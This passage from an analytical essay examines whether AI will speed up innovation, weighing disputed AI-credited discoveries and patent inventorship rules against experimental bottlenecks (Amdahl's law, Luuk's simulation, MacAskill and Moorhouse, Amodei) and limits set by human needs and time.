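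Tao has also warned that many Erdős problems stayed open because hardly anyone had tried them. A machine that can work through all of them will solve the easy ones first, so its early success rate will make it look better than it is. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. If the results hold up, they suggest that machines can now produce mathematical ideas in large numbers, though most theorems never lead to a technology.

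In September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and some become valuable tools in medicine and industry. But a research group in Copenhagen said that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If the group is right, people chose the problem and may also have supplied the central idea, though Claude could still have helped with the discovery, as Anthropic said.

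Disputes like this will be hard to avoid. A model learns from millions of documents and from whatever its users type into a conversation, so it may repeat someone's idea without anyone noticing the source. Human scientists also borrow ideas without realising it, but they draw on far fewer sources.

Peter Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, made the question easier to settle by giving agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers judged the results of the two case studies and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

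Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard on a stranger's answer to a question they have spent months on. But the outcome fits reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that their own models do well on clearly specified tasks and less well on those that require judging what is worth pursuing. A machine can quickly check whether a proof or a piece of code works, but a research paper has to persuade other researchers that it matters.

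| Case | Who chose the problem | Who found the central idea | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's evolved antenna | NASA's engineers | A program | Engineers built and launched it |
| Translation of Bun | Sumner | Sumner, with the model's help | Copies of Claude, with Sumner watching |
| Work that Claude "leads" at Anthropic | Mostly Anthropic's staff | Unknown | Mostly Claude, under supervision |
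| Protein binders | Anthropic's staff | Claude | Claude did the design work |
| Erdős problem 728 | Erdős | GPT-5.2 and Aristotle | GPT-5.2 and Aristotle |
| Enzyme system | Probably the Copenhagen group | Disputed | People and Claude |
| Kirgis and colleagues' studies | The original authors | Agents, whose results the authors rejected | Agents |

No machine clearly chose the overall problem in any of these cases. Machines supplied the central idea in several, so technology-initiated innovation, as defined here, already exists. It would be much rarer if the definition also required the machine to choose the problem. Smart's claim that machines were doing the innovating was therefore premature in 2005. It is still only partly true, but it now applies to far more inventions than the occasional antenna design.

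### Inventions without a human inventor

Every patent application has to name an inventor, so patents might show whether invention is passing from people to machines. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tested whether a machine could be named. From 2018 he applied for patents around the world on a food container and a flashing emergency light, listing his artificial intelligence system, DABUS, as the sole inventor of both.

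The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled against Thaler in 2022 because patent law defines an inventor as an individual, which the judges took to mean a human being. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in 2023. South Africa granted Thaler a patent in 2021, but its patent office doesn't examine whether an application meets all the legal requirements. Thaler had insisted that he was not the inventor, and the British judges noted that the case might well have gone differently if he had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

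Under US law, an inventor must have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of it in complete, working form. In 1994 the Federal Circuit explained that the idea must be a particular solution, not just a general goal or research plan. The US Patent and Trademark Office applied the same standard to inventions made with artificial intelligence in November 2025. Its guidance treats AI systems as tools, much like laboratory equipment.

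If an engineer only asks a machine for a better battery and the machine finds the chemistry, she has chosen the problem but hasn't conceived the invention. Strictly, the battery has no inventor and nobody can validly patent it. She could be the inventor if she used the machine's suggestions to work out the final design herself. Many real cases will fall between these two, and a company with a valuable product has a strong incentive to overstate the human contribution.

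The patent office usually has no way of knowing. It presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, and the question tends to arise only if a competitor challenges the patent in court. A company that expects such a challenge might keep the chemistry secret instead, and then the battery would never appear in the patent records.

Patent counts therefore can't show whether invention is passing to machines. If machines came to supply most of the central ideas, patents per head could rise because ideas had become easier to produce, or fall because companies preferred secrecy. Either way, nearly all recorded inventors would still be people.

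## Steps in innovation that faster thinking does not shorten

A fixed-time step in innovation is one that faster thinking doesn't shorten, such as testing a battery, growing a crop, or watching patients for side effects. If such steps take up most of the time between an idea and a product, even a very fast mind might not innovate much faster than people do.

### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this objection in late 2008 in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog, The Technium, named after his term for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was responding to a scenario in which a smarter-than-human machine takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours and works out how artificial proteins fold in a few more. It then emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later the proteins arrive by courier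 and assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly wrote that "not much" would really happen on the day after such a machine appeared.

Part of his objection was that the machine would lack data. He argued that nobody can discover how cells age by reading the existing literature, because nobody has yet done enough of the necessary experiments. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Luuk (2026) similarly argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that Archimedes, though perhaps as brilliant as Einstein, could not have arrived at relativity because he had no algebraic notation, calculus or precise measurements of light.

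Kelly also thought that collecting data would take a long time however intelligent the machine was. Most experiments on living things take days, months or years, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. He accepted that a simulated cell could run much faster than a real one, but people would still have to check the simulation against real cells.

Despite the post's mocking tone, Kelly expected artificial intelligence to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly, and denied only that the results would be instant. Kelly (2017) later listed the idea that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems as one of five assumptions with no evidence behind them.

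One part of the scenario Kelly mocked has largely come true. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that experimenters would have needed 80 years to match what AlphaFold did in one year. Kelly seems to have underestimated how much a machine can learn from existing data. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over about fifty years, and knowing a protein's structure doesn't show whether a drug that attaches to it will help patients.

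### Faster, smaller and better-chosen experiments

The futurist Michael Anissimov replied to Kelly in *Think Twice* (2013). He agreed that science needs experiments but thought that a superintelligence could do them faster, use less material, run many at once and choose more useful ones.

His example of parallel experiments is a laboratory robot that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. He imagined warehouses full of such machines running hundreds of millions of experiments at once. This would greatly increase throughput, but if a reaction takes a day, the first result still takes a day.

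Smaller experiments can be quicker as well as cheaper. Anissimov suggested that a machine could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. An object takes about 3.4 seconds to fall the tower's 56 metres and 3.4 milliseconds to fall 56 micrometres, so shrinking the distance a million-fold makes the experiment a thousand times faster. Biologists waiting for cells to divide can't save time this way, because cells in a smaller sample don't divide any sooner.

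Choosing experiments well can save much more time. Anissimov thought that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn. If each experiment takes a month and depends on the result of the last, the higher intelligence would finish in ten months instead of 83 years, even though no experiment runs faster.

He described a study to show that less data might be enough. Half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of six by seven pixels, which holds about 168 bits. But they already knew what Napoleon looked like, and would have learned very little about a stranger from the same 42 pixels. Scientists studying something new often lack that kind of prior knowledge.

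His historical evidence is stronger. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, he wrote, but the first historic flight was in 1783. If he is right, people could have built one many centuries earlier, but nobody had the idea. He also estimated that innovation ran three or four times faster than usual during the Second World War, with radar, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons all arriving within six years. This shows that more people and money can shorten some delays, although radar and the first jet aircraft already worked before the war.

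He proposed simulation as a way around the slowness of cells. Once experiments had confirmed a model of a process, a machine could run the model millions of times faster than the process itself, much as engineers now design bridges by calculation. Calculation works for bridges because engineers can ignore individual atoms, but simulating molecules atom by atom can be far slower than watching real ones. Anton 3, a supercomputer used only for such simulations, takes a day to simulate roughly 200 microseconds of a small protein's motion, so the real protein moves about 400 million times faster.

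Anissimov concluded that a superintelligence might work on a timescale of microseconds rather than months. The methods he proposed could reduce the number of month-long experiments, and sometimes replace them, but they couldn't finish one in a microsecond. A reader discussing *Think Twice* on the forum LessWrong expected the slowest parts of civilisation to limit the speed of the rest, and gave particle accelerators as the best example.

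### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. The same reasoning applies to an invention. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time, and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. In the denominator, 1 − p is the time that stays the same and p/s is the time that thinking now takes.

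If thinking takes up 90% of a project's time, thinking ten times faster makes the whole project 5.3 times faster. Thinking a hundred times faster makes it 9.2 times faster, and thinking a million times faster makes it almost exactly ten times faster. No increase in thinking speed can make the project more than ten times faster, because the other 10% of the work takes as long as before.

A ten-year drug project that spends six years in clinical trials has much less to gain. Faster thinking can shorten only the other four years, so p is 40%. Infinitely fast thinking would make the project only 1.67 times faster, and the drug would still take six years. Thinking ten times faster would already cut the total to 6.4 years.

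Amdahl's law assumes that the project stays the same. In 1988 another computer scientist, John Gustafson, pointed out that people with more computing power tend to take on bigger problems. A drug company with minds a hundred times faster could still spend four years thinking and do 400 years' worth of thinking in that time. Including the six years of trials, it would do in ten years what would have taken 406 years at the old rate, about 41 times as much work as before.

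The extra thinking helps only if it leads to a better drug. It may well do so, because about nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market. If better design raised the success rate from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, though each trial would take just as long.

The company could also run more trials at once. If it started a hundred a year instead of ten, it would finish ten times as many drugs each year from the seventh year on, assuming it could find enough patients. Amdahl's law limits how fast a single project can finish, so machines could still develop more drugs than people do, even if each drug takes at least six years.

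### A speed explosion with a three-month delay

In the four-year speed explosion, each doubling of computer speed takes two subjective years of thinking, and making the new computers takes no time. A modern factory needs about three months to turn a blank silicon disc into advanced chips, so we can suppose that every doubling includes this delay.

The first round then takes two years and three months, the next takes one year and three months, and the next takes nine months. As the thinking time shrinks towards zero, the rounds get closer and closer to three months but never become shorter. After n doublings, the total time in years is

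4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) + n/4.

The n/4 term grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings cannot happen by any finite date. There is therefore no singularity, only exponential growth with a doubling about every three months.

| Doublings | Speed compared with the start | No fixed delay | Three months per round | Two years per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 years | 2.25 years | 4 years |
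| 5 | 32 times | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 13.9 years |
| 10 | 1,024 times | just under 4 years | 6.5 years | 24 years |
| 20 | about a million times | just under 4 years | 9 years | 44 years |

Any fixed delay in each round rules out a mathematical singularity, but progress can still be rapid if the delay is short. Doubling every three months multiplies speed by 16 each year, compared with the 1.5-fold yearly growth in computing power per dollar over the past six decades. If each round also needed a new factory, which would add around two years, growth would settle at a doubling every two years, close to the historical pace of chip improvement.

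The machines might also learn to make chips faster. If every round cut the delay by a tenth, the delays would total only two and a half years, and the singularity would return after six and a half. Preventing it requires a minimum delay that no improvement can shorten. Chip-making almost certainly has one, because the chemical and thermal steps take time, but nobody knows how far below three months that minimum is.

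Developers can double the efficiency of an algorithm and run it on the chips they already have, without waiting for new ones to be made. But software development also has steps that faster thinking does not shorten, because training a large model can take months and researchers have to run many smaller experiments first.

### Which steps can shrink

Faster thinking could influence some of the reasons clinical trials take so long, but not others. Luuk estimates that in drug development, making a compound takes days to weeks, testing whether it is toxic takes weeks to months, clinical trials take years, and observing long-term effects takes decades.

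Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. US regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved only those two days, although the design also drew on years of earlier research that faster thinking might have shortened.

Researchers spent some of those eleven months waiting for volunteers to fall ill. In the main trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine, 170 of about 43,000 volunteers caught Covid-19, all but eight of them in the placebo group. Twice as many volunteers would have produced the same number of cases in roughly half the time. But if a side effect takes a year to appear, researchers have to wait that year however many volunteers they enroll.

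In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need large studies to detect the benefit. Because the number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, a drug that extends life by eight months instead of two would need about a sixteenth as many patients, and the trial could enroll them much sooner. Amodei thinks regulators could have approved the COVID-19 vaccines in about two months instead of nine.

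Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign of the outcome instead of waiting for the outcome. In HIV trials, the amount of virus in the blood replaced deaths and severe illness as the usual measure, which shortened trials from years to months. Amodei hopes for a similar measure of ageing, since waiting to see whether people live longer would take decades. But researchers have to show that the early sign predicts the outcome, and that can require the long study the sign is meant to replace.

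Plant breeders usually grow two or three generations of spring wheat a year in a glasshouse, but they can grow as many as six by keeping the lights on for 22 hours a day. They can also edit a gene directly instead of introducing it by crossing plants over several generations. They still have to test a new variety in the field for several seasons, because they can only find out how it copes with a bad year by growing it through one.

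Mice live for two or three years, so a study of whether a drug extends their lives takes years, however many mice the laboratory keeps. Cultured cells and fruit flies give faster results, but those results are less likely to apply to people.

Construction times could shrink more. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a power station or high-tech factory takes one to three years to build, excluding permits. The chip manufacturer TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024. xAI says it got its first Colossus data centre running in 122 days, partly by using an empty factory. Good planning, prefabricated parts and more workers can speed up building, and robots could work through the night. But some steps must still happen in order, such as finishing the foundations before building the walls.

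Silicon spends three months in a chip factory, much of it waiting for the next machine. The factory can finish an urgent batch much sooner by moving it to the front of every queue, but it can't do this for every batch without buying more machines.

Large scientific instruments are slow to build and slow to collect data. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, started it in 2008 and announced the discovery in 2012. Better designers might have built the collider sooner, and better analysts might have needed fewer collisions, but theory alone could not have shown that the particle existed.

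### A simulation of slow experiments

Hendrik Luuk, of Pfizer and the University of Tartu, used a simulation to estimate how much intelligence could speed up discovery when every experiment takes a fixed time. He wanted to know whether a superintelligence could acquire dangerous technology within days, but his results are also relevant to ordinary innovation.

In the simulation, an agent (a simple program) tests hypotheses one at a time. Some hypotheses would improve its technology, some are dead ends, and many become available only after the agent has confirmed others. The run ends when the agent has found every improvement it can reach. Choosing what to test takes no simulated time, so every agent effectively thinks infinitely fast. The agents differ only in how well they choose, so the simulation tests Anissimov's argument about better-chosen experiments.

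An agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability q, and otherwise picks one at random. Luuk set q at 0.1 for a regular agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. If a fraction r of the available hypotheses would bring an improvement, the chance that the next test succeeds is

q + (1 − q) × r.

When half the hypotheses are good, the superintelligent agent succeeds in 95% of its tests and the regular agent in 55%, so the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast. When one in a hundred is good, the success rates are 90.1% and 10.9%, and the superintelligent agent is 8.3 times as fast. As good hypotheses become rarer, the ratio approaches 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1) but never exceeds it.

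Luuk ran each scenario 100 times. The table shows the average time to finish for four of the scenarios. One unit is the duration of a digital test, and a physical test takes 100 units.

| Scenario | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already in place, no added dead ends | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge already in place, three added dead ends per real hypothesis | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
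| Digital work from little knowledge, nine added dead ends per real hypothesis | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Physical work from little knowledge, nine added dead ends per real hypothesis | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |

Adding dead ends raised the ratio from 1.8 to 7.5 almost entirely by slowing the regular agent; the superintelligent agent took about 13 units instead of 12. Luuk concludes that a large advantage over ordinary researchers doesn't imply fast progress, because the superintelligent agent still has to wait for every essential test. In two further scenarios, compulsory approvals cut its advantage to 2.8 for digital work and 5.5 for physical work.

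He makes an exception for digital work, where an agent can have a large advantage and also finish quickly because its tests run at computer speed. The translation of Bun was an example.

The physical scenario is less reassuring about whether a superintelligent agent would outpace a regular one than Luuk's conclusion suggests. If each physical test took a month, the superintelligent agent would finish in about ten months and the regular agent in just over seven years. Slow experiments delay both agents by the same factor, so they do not help the regular agent keep up.

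The limit of 9 also comes from the agents Luuk chose to compare, not from measurements of scientists. In the physical scenario, the superintelligent agent was about 55 times as fast as an agent that chose well less than 1% of the time. Nobody knows what q would be for a good human laboratory.

The simulation leaves out several of Anissimov's other methods. Its agents can't run tests in parallel, although many of the nine to twelve hypotheses they typically confirm may not depend on one another. A laboratory that tested every available hypothesis at once would need only as many rounds as the longest chain of dependent discoveries. Luuk replies that running more tests in parallel often doesn't shorten the decisive ones, which is true of a long clinical trial but not of every experiment.

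Each test in Luuk's simulation also takes a fixed time and gives a yes or no on one hypothesis, whereas a real experiment can provide evidence on many at once. Luuk argues that a new instrument needs testing too, but he accepts that later experiments could then be much faster and that his simulation doesn't capture this. The simulation also omits competition between developers, discoveries by reasoning alone, and the reuse of earlier results in new combinations.

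### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment will slow machines down, but they think it more likely than not that artificial intelligence will produce a century of technological progress in a decade, beginning soon after machines match human researchers. They define a century of progress as what a hundred years would bring at the recent pace, with productivity growing about 1.25% a year to roughly three and a half times its starting level.

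They start with the same kind of growth equation as Cunningham and colleagues, with economy-wide values of 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for β. Because β is so much larger than λ, progress would slow unless research effort kept growing. They calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require roughly a thousandfold increase in research effort. Even in their conservative scenario, in which developers stop increasing the computing power they use for training, machine research effort grows about ten-million-fold in ten years.

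To allow for physical work, they split research effort into two parts:

effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3,

where C is the amount of thinking, and P is physical labour and equipment. The exponent of 0.7 comes from the share of research spending that goes on labour. If C grows ten million-fold while P stays the same, effort still grows about 79,000-fold. To be cautious, they suppose that physical limits raise the required increase in thinking from a thousandfold to ten thousandfold, which is still far below ten million.

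Amdahl's law gives a very different answer. If thinking took up 70% of a project's time and nothing could shorten the rest, infinitely fast thinking would make the project only 3.3 times faster. The two calculations aren't strictly comparable, because one uses a share of spending and the other a share of time. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratory work, while under Amdahl's law it can't make up for any. Real research must lie somewhere between, since careful thought can replace many experiments but not all.

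In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a less favourable version, in which machines do the parallel tasks first and then have to wait for experiments that must be run in sequence. Extra researchers become less and less useful, and a ten million-fold increase in effort makes technology grow by about 20% a year, not far above the 15% they need. They concede that the case "no longer seems clear" once they allow for ideas getting harder to find.

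They offer other reasons to expect rapid progress. Machines could reanalyse old data and spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the best possible experiments. People could run more experiments under the direction of artificial intelligence, and robots could later run them. Slow fields also needn't hold back the average. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation might supply a century's worth of progress. That would meet their definition of a technological explosion, even though patients would have no new drugs.

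They also argue that a fixed lag of a few years would delay the start of the rapid decade but not prevent it. This is true of a lag that happens once, such as the time needed to build the first automated laboratories. A lag that recurs in every round, like the three months of chip-making in the speed explosion, limits how fast growth can become. Their conclusion is weakest where discoveries have to be made in sequence rather than in parallel.

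### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei approaches the problem by asking how much extra intelligence helps when something else is in short supply. He compares it to an air force, which gains little from hiring more pilots if it has run out of planes. His essay lists five factors that can limit what intelligence achieves:

- The outside world has its own speed, as cells, animals, hardware and people do.
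- Data may be missing, as in particle physics.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very intelligent machine could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people restrict what anyone can do.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Dario Amodei imagines millions of copies of a model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He guesses that they would make the great discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast, compressing 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.

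He thinks that talent, rather than experiments, has limited these discoveries, because the same few people often make several of them. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. This is a modern counterpart to Anissimov's balloon. But nobody can count the ideas that looked just as promising and failed in the laboratory, so successes like CRISPR may exaggerate how much depends on talent.

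Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Over ten years, the first is also 100 years of progress per year, but it leaves time for the several successive attempts that experiments and hardware need. If a drug takes about a year from start to finish, even with everything going well, ten years allow ten attempts, each using the results of earlier ones, while one year allows only one. Running more projects in parallel increases the progress made in each attempt, but it doesn't provide time for another.

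He also expects the limits to loosen. A machine that has to wait for animal experiments this year might develop a method that uses cultured cells instead, or help build an instrument that collects the missing data. MacAskill and Moorhouse hold a similar view, but Luuk's simulation differs sharply because tests in it never get faster.

### Where they disagree

Amodei's tenfold acceleration, MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in a decade, and Luuk's limit of nine are similar mostly by coincidence. Amodei is guessing about biology from his experience as a biologist. MacAskill and Moorhouse chose a century in a decade as a threshold and think progress may well exceed it. Luuk's nine is the ratio of two numbers he picked himself.

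They differ most over whether a step that takes a fixed time now will always take that long. Kelly and Luuk ask how long it must take to answer a particular question that only an experiment can settle. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider everything researchers could work on, and expect machines to turn to whatever isn't waiting for an experiment. Both views can be right, since a cure for Alzheimer's disease might take ten years of trials while thousands of other inventions arrive.

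Amodei's estimate has drawn objections from both directions. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) expects slower progress because human imperfections and legal constraints will limit it more than he thinks. A commenter on LessWrong's *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can confidently rule out ways to speed up or get around most of his bottlenecks. That doubt is reasonable for construction, queues and badly chosen experiments, but much less convincing for a side effect that takes ten years to appear, unless researchers already have an early sign that reliably predicts it.

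## Whether fixed human needs limit innovation

Even if machines found ways around every slow experiment, somebody would still have to want what the machines invented. People might already have most of what they need, lack the time to use more, or be unable to cope with faster change. Any of these could shrink the market for new technology, but it is less clear that they would make machines worse at inventing it.

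### Smart's and Carr's hierarchies

In 1943 the American psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed that people have five kinds of need: physiological needs (such as food and sleep), safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation (becoming everything one is capable of becoming). He thought people turned to a higher need once they had mostly satisfied the ones below it.

John Smart used Maslow's hierarchy of needs to explain why human-initiated innovation might level off. The summary of his review that stbalbach posted compares this leveling off to energy consumption and population growth, which Smart expected to saturate as incomes rise. A commenter in the same discussion quotes Smart calling Maslow's needs "relatively fixed". Smart wrote that people who already had enough housing and transport were pursuing innovations in social interaction, status, entertainment and self-esteem, which are abstract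 and hard to measure.

This could mean that people innovate less once they are comfortable, which would be a limit on innovation. It could also mean that they innovate as much as ever, but in areas where the results are hard to count, which would be another reason to distrust Huebner's falling curve.

Nicholas Carr, an American writer on technology, preferred the second explanation. In *The hierarchy of innovation*, a post on his blog Rough Type, he suggested that inventors had moved through five stages: technologies of survival (such as fire), social organisation (cathedrals), prosperity (the steam engine), leisure (television) and the self (Facebook or Prozac). He thought invention continued at all five levels, but money and talent went to technologies of the self because the rewards there were now greatest. An entrepreneur was more likely to get rich from a social network than from a faster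 mass transit system. Carr argued that progress looks as if it has stopped because technologies of the self change how people feel but leave the physical world much as it was.

Carr called the idea rough and offered no figures to show where the rewards were. In November 2025 the drug maker Eli Lilly passed a trillion dollars in market value, largely because of its diabetes and weight-loss drugs. Those drugs serve bodily needs, which should be near the bottom of his hierarchy. One of Carr's readers objected that if he were right, China and India would be producing all the technology of prosperity. Chinese companies now make most of the world's solar panels and batteries, but they sell many of them to rich countries, where Carr would expect people to have lost interest in them.

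Many people's basic needs are still unmet. About two billion people lack a safe and reliable supply of drinking water at home. Because they can't afford one, they add little to demand in the economic sense, which counts only what people are able and willing to pay for. Engineers already know how to supply clean water, so meeting this need depends more on investment than on new technology.

### How Maslow's theory has fared

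Maslow's hierarchy of needs became famous long before anyone had tested it properly. Berkun complains in *Why has innovation slowed down?* that it is "largely made up" from observations of American culture, and that nobody plans a day or a week in the order it gives. In 1976 Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reviewed the research on it and found little evidence that people rank their needs as Maslow said.

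Louis Tay and Ed Diener published a much bigger test in 2011, using answers from 123 countries in the Gallup World Poll. The poll asked people about money, food, shelter, safety, friendship, respect and control over their lives, and about how they felt. According to the University of Illinois' *Researchers look for ingredients of happiness around the world*, people across the world tended to be happier if they had met the needs on Maslow's list, but the order made little difference. Some people reported good relationships and self-actualisation while lacking some of the basics. Money, food and shelter mattered most to how people rated their lives as a whole, while respect, friendship and autonomy mattered most to how much they enjoyed life.

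Diener concluded that Maslow was "largely correct". Smart's argument requires needs to be much the same from one generation to the next, so the finding that people everywhere share the same needs gives it some support. Carr's stages are less well supported, because if people pursue food, friends and respect all at once, they needn't lose interest in better houses and trains as they get richer.

The objection requires that people eventually have enough, but the survey doesn't show this. *Wealth and happiness across the world* (Diener, 2010), an earlier study based on the same poll, found that well-being rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income. This means that going from $10,000 a year to $20,000 brings the same gain as going from $20,000 to $40,000. Each extra dollar adds less than the one before, but it still adds something. Economists have argued for fifty years about whether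 this pattern between rich and poor people also holds as a whole country gets richer. If it does, an economy that kept growing by the same percentage would keep adding to well-being at a steady rate.

### New products and new needs

Another reply is that needs grow along with technology. In *The curious case of needs and innovation*, van Lente writes that he hadn't needed a mobile phone twenty years earlier, but now he did because people expected him to have one. Two centuries ago nobody needed a car, because everyone lived close to whatever they had to reach. George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, started by imagining a mass market for photography rather than responding to public demand for snapshots. He replaced fragile glass plates with celluloid rolls, and then persuaded people to buy the cameras.

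Van Lente also criticises explaining a product's success by a "latent need" that people had all along. Usually the only evidence for the need is that the product sold, so the explanation is circular. The fixed-needs argument is also circular if its supporters treat every failed product as proof that people already had enough.

Smart could answer that the phone serves an old need, to talk to friends and family, by new means. That is a reasonable description, but if one unchanging need can sustain the letter, the telegraph, the telephone and the video call, then having few needs doesn't limit people to few inventions. People have always needed to see in the dark, yet the economists Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated that the average person in the United Kingdom used 6,500 times as much artificial light in 2000 as in 1800, and paid less than a three-thousandth of the price for it.

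Lower costs often increase total use in this way. In *Exploring the conditions for sustainability with open-ended innovation* (2025), Princepe, Quiñinao and colleagues cite the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that using a resource more efficiently can raise total consumption of it. In their mathematical model, new technologies appear at random and spread if conditions suit them. In one of the model's two outcomes, the population levels off and the environment survives while innovation continues, so Smart's comparison with population growth is not decisive. But they assumed from the start that innovation was open-ended, so the model isn't evidence that it is.

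In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes made a forecast that tests the fixed-needs argument. He expected people in rich countries to be four to eight times better off within a century and to work only three hours a day. Skidelsky (2024), in *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair*, traces the forecast to an old idea that humanity could meet its material needs and then turn to other things. Incomes in Britain and the United States have risen by about as much as Keynes expected, but most full-time employees there still work about eight hours a day. Some would prefer shorter hours and can't get them, but people have mostly used the extra income to buy more.

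Keynes made an exception for the desire to feel superior to other people, which he thought might be insatiable. Innovation can't satisfy everyone's desire for status. If every runner gets better shoes, the race still has one winner, and all the runners have a reason to want the next pair.

The desire for health and longer life has no obvious limit either. Robert Hall and Charles Jones argued in 2007 that as people get richer, a third car adds much less to their lives than another year to enjoy what they already own. They projected that Americans might reasonably spend more than 30% of national income on health by the middle of the century. On this view, people want medical innovation more as their other needs are met.

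Curiosity may be just as hard to exhaust, since answering a scientific question usually raises several more. Bernard Mandeville wrote in 1732 of people's "violent Fondness for change, and greater Eagerness after Novelties" (quoted in Godin, 2008).

Some needs can be fully met. A person can eat only so much, and in the nineteenth century the statistician Ernst Engel found that richer families spend a smaller share of their income on food. Smart's argument holds for calories, and perhaps for the number of beds in a house, but not for everything people buy.

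### 5,800 waking hours

A person who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 5,840 hours a year. No invention can lengthen the day, so time might limit what people can use even if their wants are unlimited.

Gary Becker built this into economics in 1965. He pointed out that people seldom enjoy a purchase by itself and usually have to add their own time to it. The full price of an activity is

p + w × t,

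where p is the money it costs, t is the hours it takes, and w is the value of an hour, which Becker took from the person's wage. Suppose a concert ticket costs $60, the evening takes three hours, and the concertgoer earns $20 an hour. The full price is $120, and half of it is time. If her wage doubles, the full price rises to $180, and two-thirds of it is time. A free ticket would then save her only $60 of the $180. Faster innovation can drive p towards zero, but after that it hardly reduces the full price, much as faster thinking hardly shortens a project that consists mostly of clinical trials.

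In *The Harried Leisure Class* (1970), the Swedish economist Staffan Burenstam Linder argued that when an hour at work earns more, an hour of leisure has to give more pleasure to be worth taking. People therefore crowd more goods into it. Linder imagined a man who, after dinner, drinks coffee, smokes a cigar, sips cognac, reads a newspaper, listens to a concerto and entertains his wife, all at once. People also give up pastimes that need a lot of time and few goods, and spend less time looking after what they own.

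People have even less time to use each product if new products take time to learn. Suppose someone uses her products one at a time, replaces a fifth of them every year, and needs two hours to learn each new one.

| Products in use | Hours a year spent learning | Time left to use each product |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 58 hours |
| 1,000 | 400 | 5.4 hours |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 11 minutes |
| 14,600 | 5,840 | none |

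At 14,600 products, she would spend all her waking hours learning to use them and have no time left to use any. She would stop buying long before that, so on these assumptions human time firmly limits how many products one person can use.

But the assumptions leave out most of the ways technology avoids the limit. A vaccine takes minutes of a person's time and protects her for years, and roof insulation works without anyone's attention. A better battery takes up no more of the day than the one it replaces. A washing machine frees hours for other things, and a treatment that adds a healthy year to someone's life adds 5,840 waking hours.

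People also differ in what they use. If eight billion people each used 1,000 products, and every product needed 10,000 users to be worth making, the world could support 800 million different products. Companies buy a great deal of new technology too, including machines that run unattended overnight.

Waking hours matter most for things that people have to watch, read or play. YouTube has said that its users upload more than 500 hours of video every minute, enough to fill a viewer's waking year in less than 12 minutes of uploads. Most of the videos find few viewers, and a new hit mainly takes time away from old ones. The shortage of human time has reduced the average video's audience without reducing the number of videos people make. Machines could similarly produce a flood of inventions, most of which would go unused and so would not be innovations.

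### Too much change

The American writer Alvin Toffler thought change would overwhelm people before they ran out of time. In *Future Shock* (1970), he used the title phrase for the stress and disorientation people suffer when too much changes too quickly. He believed scientists could discover how much change a human being can absorb.

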